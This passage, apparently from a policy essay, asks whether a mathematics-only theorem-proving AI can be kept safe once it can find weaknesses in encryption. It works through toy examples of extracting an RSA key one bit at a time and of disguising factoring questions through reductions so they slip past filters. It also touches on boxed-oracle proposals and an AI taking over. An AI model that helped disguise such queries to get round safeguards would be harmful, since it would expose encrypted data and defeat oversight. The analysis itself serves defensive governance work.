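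### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody who knows has publicly identified the affected schemes. The NSA's advisory offers few clues because it tells operators to remove methods that were already unapproved for its most sensitive networks, and Matishak and Martin note that it does not say anyone has broken or weakened them. Prince advised people to prepare as though two common families of public-key methods were at risk, but the cryptography researcher Nadim Kobeissi told people not to treat rumours about particular schemes as fact, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*.

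The severity of the weaknesses is equally uncertain. Like the faster attack on AES, an attack based on them might still be too slow to be practical. To judge the threat, cryptographers would need to know how much computation and memory an attack takes against keys of the size people use. They had this information for the attack on HAWK, but not for these weaknesses.

It isn't clear how much of the work the AI did, either. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the discoveries, whereas the companies wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing models. A model might have found everything after a one-line request, or specialists might have guided it for months. The companies also haven't said whether the models relied on the research literature, so we can't tell whether a mathematics-only AI could have done the same.

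Supporters of mathematics-only AI rely heavily on the fact that anyone can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. But when the operators keep a result secret, outsiders can't check it, and have to trust the operators about whether it is correct, how dangerous it is and what they have done with it.

If the companies publish their methods once most systems have moved to new encryption, cryptographers could work out how practical the attacks were. If they also release the dates of their discoveries and reports, people could see how long each company alone knew of its discovery and judge whether it reported promptly. It will be much harder to find out whether anybody secretly used the weaknesses in the meantime.

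## Whether dangerous theorems can be separated from useful ones

OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to do with their discoveries because researchers had already made them. It would be simpler if nobody could get such results from a machine. The operators of a mathematics-only AI could try to ensure this by forbidding only questions about encryption. This would work if dangerous theorems looked different from useful ones or came from a different part of mathematics.

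### A key from yes-or-no answers

A small example shows how a thief can recover a private key from answers to textbook questions of the form "Does N have a factor between 2 and m?" Take N to be 3,599, which is the product of two primes. In binary, N has 12 digits, or bits, and each prime has six, so the smaller prime lies between 32 and 63. An operator can find it by asking a sealed prover, which releases only one bit per question, whether N has a factor in each of these ranges:

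| Range | Answer | The smaller prime is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 47 | No | 48 to 63 |
| 2 to 55 | No | 56 to 63 |
| 2 to 59 | Yes | 56 to 59 |
| 2 to 57 | No | 58 or 59 |
| 2 to 58 | No | 59 |

Dividing 3,599 by 59 gives the other prime, 61. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so five answers narrow 32 candidates to one. A typical RSA number has 2,048 bits and each of its primes has 1,024. That leaves 2¹⁰²³ candidates for the smaller prime, so the operator needs 1,023 answers.

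The first question is the hard one, because in practice the prover has to factor N to settle it. The remaining questions only let the same prime out of the box one bit at a time. Destroying each proof doesn't prevent this, because the prover can find the factors again for the next question.

A 0 could mean either that the statement is false or that the prover failed to find a proof. To tell which, the operator also asks for a proof of the opposite statement, that N has no factor in the range. The attack fails if the prover can't prove either statement, so a sealed prover protects the key only if it is too weak to settle these questions.

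*No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* describes how much a single bit could reveal in an ideal case. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If a machine could determine, for any statement, whether these axioms prove it, people could find out whether any given program will ever stop by asking whether the axioms prove that it stops after some number of steps. No real machine can do this for every program, but a strong prover could do it for many. A thief could write a program that looks for a factor of N up to m and stops only if it finds one, and then ask whether the program stops.

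### The same question in other words

A filter that blocked questions about factors might well let through one restated as a question about whether a program stops. Mathematicians call this kind of restatement a reduction. It turns one problem into another so that solving the second also solves the first.

*On Oracle Factoring of Integers* (Dabrowski, Pomykała and Shparlinski, 2019) lists several reductions for factoring. One uses Euler's function φ(N), which counts the whole numbers up to N that share no factor with N other than 1. If N is the product of two primes p and q, then φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1) = N − (p + q) + 1. For N = 3,599, φ(N) is 3,480, so p + q = 3,599 − 3,480 + 1 = 120. The two numbers that add up to 120 and multiply to 3,599 are 59 and 61. Anyone who can get φ(N) from a prover can therefore find the factors with school algebra.

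The filter would also have to block questions about the smallest power of a number that leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and about discrete logarithms, the whole-number version of ordinary logarithms. Dabrowski and colleagues add their own method, which counts the solutions of equations such as y² = x(x² − b), keeping only remainders on division by N. It finds a factor of almost all whole numbers. This guarantee doesn't cover all RSA numbers, because they are unusual in having only two prime factors, but a filter designer could hardly ignore the method for that reason.

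Factoring can also be written as an optimization problem. Lipton (2012), in *how not to prove integer factoring is in p*, restates factoring N as a search for two whole numbers x and y, both at least 2 and less than N, that minimize (N − xy)². He gives this as an example of an approach that does not show factoring to be easy. Restating the problem needn't make it easier, but a thief with a good enough prover could use the restatement to disguise a request to factor N.

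A filter could check whether a question contains a known public key, but a thief could multiply the key by 3 first. If the key is 3,599, the thief could ask whether 10,797 has a factor between 4 and 47, which is the same as asking whether 3,599 has one between 2 and 47.

A better filter would have to work out whether the answer to a question could help someone find a factor, which is itself a mathematical problem and can be as hard as any other. The operators could set the prover to look for reductions, and it would probably find all the ones above, but its failure to find one for a new question wouldn't prove that none exists. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that the two teams that attacked HAWK took different mathematical paths. A filter designed around one attack could easily have missed the other.

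Leaving cryptography out of the prover's training would not help much either. The attack on HAWK depended on an extra symmetry of a lattice, which a pure mathematician might look for out of curiosity.

### What each limit would cost

Operators who can't judge a question's content could limit the number of answers instead, but a thief may need far fewer than 1,023. Maurer's *On the Oracle Complexity of Factoring Integers* (1995) describes a method by Rivest and Shamir that needs a third as many answers as N has bits, or about 683 for a 2,048-bit number. Dabrowski and colleagues mention one by Don Coppersmith that needs about a quarter, or 512.

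Maurer's own method reduces the number of questions to any fraction of the number of bits in N, however small, if N is large enough and a plausible but unproved conjecture is true. It relies on an older way of factoring, which is fast if the user chooses a lucky elliptic curve (a type of equation). The user asks the oracle where a lucky curve appears in a very long list, then uses that curve to factor N. Although Maurer pointed out that his result didn't directly threaten real systems, because they contain no all-knowing oracles, a strong enough prover would come uncomfortably close to being one.

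A thief can also guess some of the answers. If the quota leaves the thief 20 yes-or-no answers short, there are only about a million combinations to try.

The quota would be harder on honest users. A 1,024-bit prime holds as much information as 128 characters of text, and a circuit design or an interesting proof is usually much longer. Any quota small enough to protect the key would therefore also stop people from extracting most of the useful results one bit at a time.

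A list of approved statements would be much safer. If a committee chose 50 famous conjectures in advance and the prover released one bit about each, a thief would learn almost nothing of use. Even the truth of an important conjecture might not help him, because he usually needs a number or a method. Dabrowski and colleagues note that one proof of the link between Euler's function and factoring assumes a generalized form of the Riemann Hypothesis. But a thief doesn't need to know that a method always works, because he can try it and check whether the factors it gives multiply to N.

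An approved list can therefore separate dangerous results from harmless ones, but it removes most of a prover's value. Mathematicians often don't know what to ask until they have seen the answer to an earlier question, and they learn more from reading a proof than from knowing that one exists. If the operators release the proofs, the danger returns, because a proof of an approved statement might contain a fast algorithm that the committee didn't expect.

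*Human review of each question* would be more flexible, and it could work well against a clumsy thief. If reviewers had only a 1% chance of noticing something wrong with each question, a thief who asked 1,023 questions would have about a 0.003% chance of going unnoticed. The chance would be 0.6% with 512 questions and 82% with 20. These figures are optimistic because they treat each question as an independent chance to catch the thief, and a disguise that fools a reviewer once will probably fool the same reviewer again. Review would also take up the time of the few specialists who can recognise an attack, and honest mathematicians would have to show strangers their unfinished ideas.

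*Limits on computation* would stop a prover from factoring large numbers by known methods. In a September 2021 conversation that the AI safety researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky later published, Yudkowsky described a similar tactic of limiting some internal setting of an AI and raising the limit slowly, only as far as the problem requires. He didn't think such tactics would make a powerful AI safe, even in combination. In mathematics, nobody knows how much computation it will take to find an undiscovered method. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours, and a limit strict enough to prevent it would presumably also prevent a good deal of harmless research. Users could also divide a long proof into smaller results that each stay within the limit.

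*Delayed release* would slow the halving method, because each question depends on the answer to the one before. With a delay of one day per answer, the thief would need 1,023 days, and the bank might have changed its key by then. But he could instead use the simplest method that Maurer describes, which asks separately for each bit of the smallest prime factor, so he could submit all 1,024 questions on Monday and have the key on Tuesday. A delay of ten or twenty years would give engineers time to replace an encryption method that a new theorem had broken. But it would also delay every useful result for just as long, and somebody would have to guard the answers in the meantime.

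### A machine that cannot refuse

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced safeguards against new attacks on encryption. One way to provide such safeguards is to train a general-purpose model to refuse to help with such attacks. A mathematics-only AI can't learn to refuse in this way, because the ignorance that makes it unlikely to manipulate people also keeps it from recognising an attack.

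It's unclear how much protection is lost. A careful thief using a general-purpose model will leave out the bank and type only the formal statement, which gives the model little more information than the prover would have. The model might still identify the number as a likely cryptographic key from its length, or prompt the user to explain what the answer is for. This would stop some thieves, especially careless ones, but others could also get past a trained refusal by using a reduction to disguise the problem.

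Developers could restore part of the safeguard with rules stated in mathematical terms. For example, they could train the prover to decline any question whose answer would make it easy to factor a number of more than 500 digits. The prover could follow this rule without any information about why people care about large numbers. Someone with knowledge of the world would have to write and update a list of such rules, and the list would cover only problems that people already knew to be important. It would also block honest research into factoring. Neither kind of refusal restrains operators who control the training, because they can train a version that doesn't refuse.

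Another option is to put the knowledge in a separate system. *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz's post on AI systems with deliberately limited abilities, discusses a whimsical proposal in which developers would train a scientific AI entirely on texts in Sumerian, an ancient language that almost nobody reads. A weaker AI would translate its output into English only if the subject was medical research. The post doesn't necessarily treat this as a serious plan, but it usefully points out that the abilities of the whole arrangement matter, rather than those of one model.

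Like any AI that reviews theorems, a gatekeeper would need knowledge of the world, and it would also need to understand the mathematics. One that was weak at mathematics might block a question containing a well-known bank's public key, but it would miss a reduction it couldn't follow. One that could follow every reduction would be a general-purpose AI with great mathematical skill, which the restriction to mathematics was supposed to avoid.

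### Useful enough to save the world

Mateusz hopes to find a "Goldilocks Zone" of AI systems that are capable enough to bring great benefits but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an existing example. He calls a field high-risk if the abilities needed for great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. An AI that searches for drugs needs to understand chemistry, which is a different ability from persuading people, one of those on his list of abilities it should not have. For a theorem prover, skill at number theory might be both an ability it needs and one it should not have.

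In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little, but that he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody. He also said that he would turn to theorem-proving AI if a proof alone could save the world.

He gave some reasons why a prover might be easier to build safely than other powerful AI. It might succeed by memorising an enormous number of shallow patterns and searching very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He pointed out that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove small results on the way to large ones, but he thought a separate search program might direct the prover without being able to reflect on itself. Science seemed more dangerous to him because it involves forming hypotheses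 about the real world and often planning experiments.

He couldn't name a theorem that would save the world. He told Ngo that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could do the job, but the tasks he could think of that would save the world seemed much more dangerous than proving theorems, as did the profitable ones.

Yudkowsky makes the same complaint in a dialogue in another Arbital entry, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to escape or manipulate its keepers. She offers to seal it in a chamber on the Moon, tell it nothing about its hardware, and let it send only a few bits. Finally she proposes that it output proofs of predetermined theorems in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. A verifier would output 0 or 1 and then be destroyed by thermite. Bob agrees that this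 might work, but says the system is now useless.

Alice suggests asking about the Riemann Hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the machine could advance mathematics by two hundred years. He says that his own field, the mathematics of making AI safe, would advance by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. When she proposes having the machine suggest theorems about AI design, he worries that it would slip in a trick that let it take over.

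Bob's last worry applies only if the machine has goals, and under the safety case for a mathematics-only AI it has none. His complaint about uselessness is more relevant here, because whether the machine is useful depends on what the user wants. Alice's final design is safe from thieves mainly because somebody has fixed the theorems in advance. If the operator could choose them freely and keep replacing the verifier, a thousand answers from the machine would be very useful for robbing a bank, even if it were still no use for saving the world. Mateusz says that people wouldn't bother to deploy a system that could do a lot of damage and little good. He adds in a footnote that he is assuming they know this and are not malicious. That assumption excludes thieves, but an intelligence agency might sincerely count reading its rivals' messages as a benefit.

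A prover strong enough to prevent a catastrophe could also be dangerous. Stopping every dangerous AI project by force requires the ability to overpower people who don't want to stop, and that ability would work against anyone else too. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* describes a plan to help enforce research bans that has this problem, and expects the plan to require a mathematical AI that is strong in computer science, which a codebreaker would also want.

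This dilemma is serious for results that help by defeating somebody, but much less so for results that help in other ways. For example, improving an algorithm for designing bridges doesn't turn it into a weapon. If enough theorems protect people without giving anyone power over others, operators could concentrate on those.

### Verified software as a test

A program is verified if there is a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. In 2009 a team in Australia finished such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. Mateusz suggests that an AI that writes software should have to supply formal guarantees when the risks are high, and a good prover could make those guarantees much easier to produce.

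The attacker and the defender begin with the same question, such as whether any input makes a certain program write data outside its own memory. If such an input exists, finding it proves the answer is yes, and an attacker may be able to use it to break in. If a proof shows that none exists, users know the program doesn't have this flaw, and an attacker learns only that they need to try something else.

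However, the defender can change the program, fixing each flaw the prover finds until it proves that none remain. After that, even a far stronger prover can't find a flaw of that kind, provided that the specification is right and the hardware works as expected. Ordinary testing gives less protection. If a program has 20 flaws and testers have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they will find all 20 only about 36% of the time, and an attacker may need only one that they missed.

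Software verification therefore helps defenders more than attackers, at least in the long run. The transition could be difficult, because an attacker with a prover can search everyone's old programs for flaws while their owners are still writing specifications. But verification is an exception to the dilemma of usefulness, since a stronger prover would let people verify larger programs without making the verified ones easier to attack.

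Cryptography shares only some of this advantage. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) returns to a 2010 essay in which he wrote that the mathematics of cryptography greatly favours the defender. For example, adding one bit to the key of a symmetric cipher doubles the work of an attacker who has to try every key, but adds almost no work for the user. However, a new theorem can let the attacker avoid trying every key, and longer keys aren't always a practical answer, as with HAWK. Even a perfectly verified program that uses RSA is not protected against someone who can factor the RSA modulus.

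A proof that an encryption scheme has no fast attack would be the closest equivalent to a verified program. Such a theorem would be almost purely protective, but nobody has proved one for any public-key scheme. A mathematician who asks a prover for one also can't choose the result, because the scheme may have a fast attack and the prover may find it.

Nobody can tell whether a question about encryption has a dangerous or a useful answer until somebody has seen it, so a ban on such questions would block both kinds. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green, who thought in July that AI was getting good at cryptanalysis at an ideal time, while the world was still choosing new public-key schemes. In the best case, Green wrote, people would gain real confidence in the problems behind those schemes. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade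 encryption systems*, expects that AI mathematics may reveal more weaknesses or help to find better protection.

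## Whether secrecy, disclosure and access rules can contain the hazard

If operators can't reliably contain dangerous theorems, they have to decide what to do with the ones that get out. The governance view depends on somebody handling those theorems well. People in computer security have long dealt with a similar problem when a researcher finds a software flaw before a criminal does.

### Why a theorem is harder to disclose than a bug

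A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells the browser's maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details, often 90 days ahead. The maker writes a patch, users' computers install it, and the researcher then publishes. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works because one company can repair the flaw for everybody and the browser still does its job afterwards.

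Before it attacked HAWK, Claude had found errors in cryptographic libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use to encrypt data. Anthropic attributes those errors to how programmers had implemented the algorithms, so correcting the code was enough. The weakness in HAWK was in the mathematics. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and told NIST's public mailing list when it published the attack in July. The disclosure went smoothly, but the designers could simply withdraw HAWK because nobody was using it.

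A fast way to factor large numbers would break RSA itself, so there would be no faulty code to patch. Longer keys would help against a small improvement in factoring but not against a fast general method. Nobody can withdraw RSA from use, so every user would have to move to another scheme. A bank that moved early would have to keep accepting RSA until its customers' phones supported the new scheme.

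The finder of a mathematical weakness must also warn far more people, any of whom may leak it. If the finder privately warns 200 organisations, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that none of them leaks is only about 13%.

Anthropic's lattice results leaked even though they threatened nobody's messages. Al Bayan's *ماذا عرف عمالقة التكنولوجيا ولم يكشفوه؟*, an Arabic news report, dates the company's briefing of a group of cryptographers to 16 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* mentions an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that month. By 26 November, Nature had published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Three days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency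 entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title. thezvi reports that somebody had recovered the title by the next morning. A hash hides a title only if the title is hard to guess, and Hoskinson had not added random characters to make guessing harder.

Knodel points out that the attempt to calm people made matters worse. A group of respected cryptographers set up a website and promised a statement, and the public took the group's existence as a sign of disaster. thezvi quotes one critic, Elliot Glazer, who blamed the panic on everyone who had kept the secret for weeks, and replies that people will complain about any warning until something goes badly wrong. Glazer has a point here because this result turned out not to need secrecy, but Anthropic could hardly have been sure of that before outside cryptographers examined it.

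### Hours to find, years to replace

Claude took 60 hours to find its attack on HAWK and about a week to find its attack on AES. NIST puts the time needed to bring a new algorithm into general use at 10 to 20 years, and even ten years is nearly 1,500 times as long as 60 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because a practical attack on RSA, if there is one, might take far longer to find. Governments have had a head start too, since they were already preparing for quantum computers. President Trump signed an executive order in June to speed up the change to new algorithms, according to the joint statement that the NSA published on 2 December.

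Some companies can move quickly. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, the day after the NSA's warning. Hospitals and power companies will take longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that under Britain's timetable, large organisations need only have a plan ready by 2028. Hardware may be slowest. Many devices check the manufacturer's signature at startup with a key fixed in a chip at the factory. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that such parts may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Their owners would have to buy new ones.

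Even a quick move would not protect old messages. A small example of a method Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976 shows why. A customer and a bank openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The customer secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The bank secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵, and sends 19. The customer then raises 19 to the power 6, and the bank raises 8 to the power 15. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 2, which becomes their shared key.

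An eavesdropper who records this exchange has 23, 5, 8 and 19 but needs the 6 or the 15. Nobody has published a practical way to find the secret numbers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. If somebody discovers one in 2036, anyone with a recording from 2026 can use it to calculate the key and read whatever that key encrypted. Websites commonly pick fresh secret numbers for each visit and then delete them, which protects old messages from a thief who later breaks into the bank's computers. It doesn't protect them from someone who has the new method, because the recording already contains everything needed to calculate the key. CBS News quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose.

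Preparing for future breaks can make them less damaging. The review group of cryptographers recommended hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had an independent 10% chance of being broken within a decade, the chance of both being broken would be 1%. (The true figure would be higher if the same prover was good at attacking both.) The group also wanted systems whose owners can quickly swap one scheme for another. Unlike the other measures available, these precautions work against the prover's operators as well as outsiders. Even the prover's owner couldn't read messages protected by a hybrid using a theorem that breaks only one of its schemes.

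### Locking up the model and its results

Restricting access is the obvious first response to a dangerous result, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so in December. This limits outsiders as long as they can't steal what the company is withholding.

In the same week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might not be able to stop a determined state. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Daily Sabah's publication of the Reuters account, says two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. Reuters could not verify this. Newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek news report, explains that level 3 should stop ordinary criminals but not states with advanced capabilities. It adds that the rating assesses the companies' defences and does not show that anyone has stolen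 a model.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, gave the newspaper the same assessment under her own name. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level.

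RAND's scale concerns the theft of a model's weights, and a theorem is much easier to steal. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A description of a new factoring method might take up 200 kilobytes, ten million times less, and an employee could memorize the main idea. A company with enough security to notice someone taking terabytes of weights could therefore still lose the result.

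Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving employees less access. These measures would slow the companies down, which is presumably one reason they haven't done more. A mathematics-only AI could work in isolation more easily than a general-purpose model, because it doesn't need the web and somebody could carry questions in and answers out by hand. This is an advantage of restricting an AI to mathematics, though a company that sold answers online would lose most of it.

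Cutting employees' access leaves fewer people who could steal a code-breaking method, but also fewer who would know if their employer was misusing one. A security rating won't show that drawback.

### Whether slower research would help

Goldwasser argued on 4 December that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, an objection to the suggestion that companies should stop looking for results they can't keep safe. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement the next day.

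The strength of the argument depends on how close adversaries are to finding the same results and how well the companies guard theirs. Suppose an adversary has a 40% chance of finding a certain weakness on its own within five years, and a 20% chance of stealing it if a company finds it first. The company's research raises the adversary's chance of learning of the weakness from 40% to 52%, but it also ensures that defenders hear about it. That looks like a good trade if the warning comes early enough for defenders to change their encryption, and a worse one if the change takes ten years and the attack comes two years after the warning.

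The argument also assumes that the legitimate researchers are not the danger. This is reasonable for an academic who publishes her results, and perhaps for the two companies. But someone worried about operators could accept that an adversary would find the weakness anyway and still ask what the first finder will do with it.

### When a government keeps a weakness

The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw that one of its agencies finds or to keep it for spying. Under rules the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the public. This puts some limits on the government as an operator, but the officials meet in secret and all work for the government. The process doesn't require a private company to disclose anything.

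Suppose keeping a weakness secret is worth $1 billion a year in intelligence, and the loss would be $10 billion if a rival found it too. Secrecy is then worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of a rival finding it is below 10%. AI should raise that chance, which favours disclosure. But publishing a mathematical attack in full could leave people exposed for the decade it takes them to move to a replacement. A government might reasonably announce that a weakness exists and withhold the method, as happened in December.

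A government can also lose control of what it keeps secret. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a way into Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept for its own use. About a month later, EternalBlue helped spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The damage was severe even though Microsoft had already released a patch.

The best test of secrecy in mathematics began in the 1970s, when IBM was designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) and consulted the NSA about it. IBM's designers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ.

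Ciphers like DES mix in the key by flipping each bit of the data where the key has a 1. This doesn't change which bits differ between two strings, so the attacker can follow the difference through this step without knowing the key. For example, 1100 and 1010 differ in their middle two bits, and with the key 0111 they become 1011 and 1101, which differ in the same two bits. Later the cipher replaces short strings of bits using fixed tables, and some differences come out of the tables more often than others. With enough pairs, the attacker can use this bias to work out parts of the key.

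Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. They found that it worked well against several other ciphers, but that DES was surprisingly resistant. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's team, explained that the designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead.

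IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about sixteen years. Users of DES benefited because their cipher was stronger than outsiders realised. Designers elsewhere, who did not know the method, went on making ciphers that the NSA could have used it to attack. Outsiders also could not tell whether the tables in DES had been designed to protect the cipher or to sabotage it, and some suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. That suspicion was wrong, but they were right to worry about the cipher's 56-bit key. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days by trying the possibilities.

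This history supports the worry about operators, although secrets don't always last so long. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found what is essentially RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had found it independently by 1977, which ended the agency's exclusive knowledge within four years.

### Proving that an attack exists without revealing it

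If someone gives a warning but withholds the method behind it, people have to take the warning on trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser introduced with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s, can reduce the need for trust by convincing people that a statement is true without revealing why.

Suppose you have a red ball and a green one and want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ, without telling him which is which. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them to you and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

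Google's researchers used such a proof for an attack on elliptic curve cryptography, which replaces the whole numbers in Diffie and Hellman's method with points on a curve. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits (its basic components) could break a common curve in minutes. No such computer exists, but earlier estimates were nearly twenty times higher. The researchers thought it was time to stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks, so they withheld their circuits, the sequences of operations that the computer would carry out.

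They also worried about frightening people with a claim that nobody could check, since a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. They could not wait for everyone to fix the problem either. Up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoins may be dormant, many because their owners have lost the keys, and nobody can move coins to a safer scheme without the keys.

Google's proof tests the hidden circuit on inputs derived from a hash of the circuit itself, so the company couldn't choose convenient ones. Passing these tests shows the circuit is right on nearly all inputs, though not necessarily all. If a circuit gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs, it would have about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, called this a reasonable approach to a problem with "no good precedent".

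Two weeks after Google published its proof, the security company Trail of Bits produced one that seemed to show an even better circuit. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had no such circuit and had exploited bugs in Google's proof software. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims survived.

The secret didn't last either. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others matched the circuits and improved on them in two months. Gidney, one of the Google paper's authors, wrote that the team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". A participant in a NIST mailing-list discussion, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), had found the numbers unsurprising and guessed they came from optimizations similar to those in published work. Rivals had also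 learned from Google's announcement, as from the December warnings, that there was something to find.

Two months is still useful if it lets defenders start earlier, and the method would suit a mathematics-only AI well because its results already come with checkable proofs. An operator could in principle show in zero knowledge that the checker had accepted a proof that some algorithm factors 617-digit numbers within a stated number of steps, without revealing the algorithm. If an attack is fast enough to run, the operator could demonstrate it more easily by publishing the prime factors of a famous challenge number that nobody else has been able to factor.

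The public would have learned more about the December weaknesses from either demonstration than from the joint statement. But a zero-knowledge proof limits outsiders much more than operators. It keeps the method from outsiders for a while and stops an operator from exaggerating, but an operator who wants to read other people's messages will not publish one. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* invites other researchers to agree on norms for disclosure, which are welcome but don't help much against someone who prefers to keep a weakness secret.

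### Splitting control between several parties

The three-out-of-five arrangement that AI Frontiers proposed for issuing keys would limit the providers and any government that could compel only two of them.

A scheme that Shamir published in 1979 makes this possible. If the secret is 7, one can choose a formula such as 7 + 2x + 3x² and give each provider the formula's value for a different x: 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92 for x from 1 to 5. Any three of these values determine the whole formula, including the 7, but many formulas of this kind fit any two. Real versions use remainders on division by a large prime, so that two values reveal nothing about the secret. This secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard, so no theorem could let two providers recover the secret.

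If each of the five providers had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9%. But independence is difficult to achieve. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that would let investigators listen in with legal authority. The plan split each chip's key between two agencies, but both belonged to the same government. Few people wanted the chip, and they could use other encryption instead.

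The same idea could limit a prover's operators. Five institutions in different countries could hold shares of the key that unlocks its answers, with three shares needed to open one, so that no company could read them alone. But anyone who saw an opened answer could remember it, and splitting the key again wouldn't help. The method also needs operators who are willing to give up sole control, and a state that built a prover to break codes would not agree to that.

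### Watching the operators

Someone outside the company could instead check what the operators do. Daily Sabah reports that in December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems so they could assess what the models can do and how good the safety measures are. For a prover, evaluators would also need to see which questions the operators ask and what happens to the answers.

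This makes each evaluator who sees a code-break one more person who could use or leak it. To reduce this problem, the operator could publish a hash of each result on the day the prover finds it, this time with random characters mixed in, and reveal the result years later. Anyone could then check how long the operator had known. Such a record would have shown how promptly Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries. But an operator could leave out results it wanted to hide, so the machine would have to publish the hashes automatically, and an outsider would have to make sure that nobody had switched this off.

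*Arsonists At The Party*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, complains that AI companies helped create the danger and now help shape the response. The comparison with arson is unfair, because the weaknesses existed before any model found them, but the complaint about influence is valid. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, or on a government that wants the results for itself, have a reason not to investigate too thoroughly.

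### What supporters of governance have to concede

Secrecy, disclosure and access rules work best against the thief the governance view started with, because a company can check his identity, refuse him an account and keep its results from him. These measures work less well against a state that can steal a result or rediscover it independently, and they can't take back messages that somebody has already recorded. Access rules can also do little when someone asks an innocent question that has a dangerous answer.

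Access rules don't restrain operators in the same way, since operators usually administer them. Restraining operators requires someone else who can block them, such as a court, a foreign institution that holds a share of the key, or an evaluator they can't dismiss. Supporters of the governance view who ask for such restraints have accepted that the operators' power is dangerous and that the prover's good behaviour doesn't remove the danger, which is most of what their opponents claim.

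The need to govern a prover's operators doesn't show that the prover is misaligned, and making it more obedient to them wouldn't prevent misuse. Similarly, if a bank manager can open the vault alone, the steel isn't defective, and the bank can fit a second lock and give the key to someone else. If controls on the prover really made misuse by its operators impossible, critics who call it unsafe because of such misuse would have to concede that their objection no longer applied.

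Still, many of the restraints on a prover's operators have to be built into the machine, including the split key, the automatic record and the isolation from outside networks. The builder therefore can't leave them all to legislators, and shouldn't call the prover safe until they are in place.
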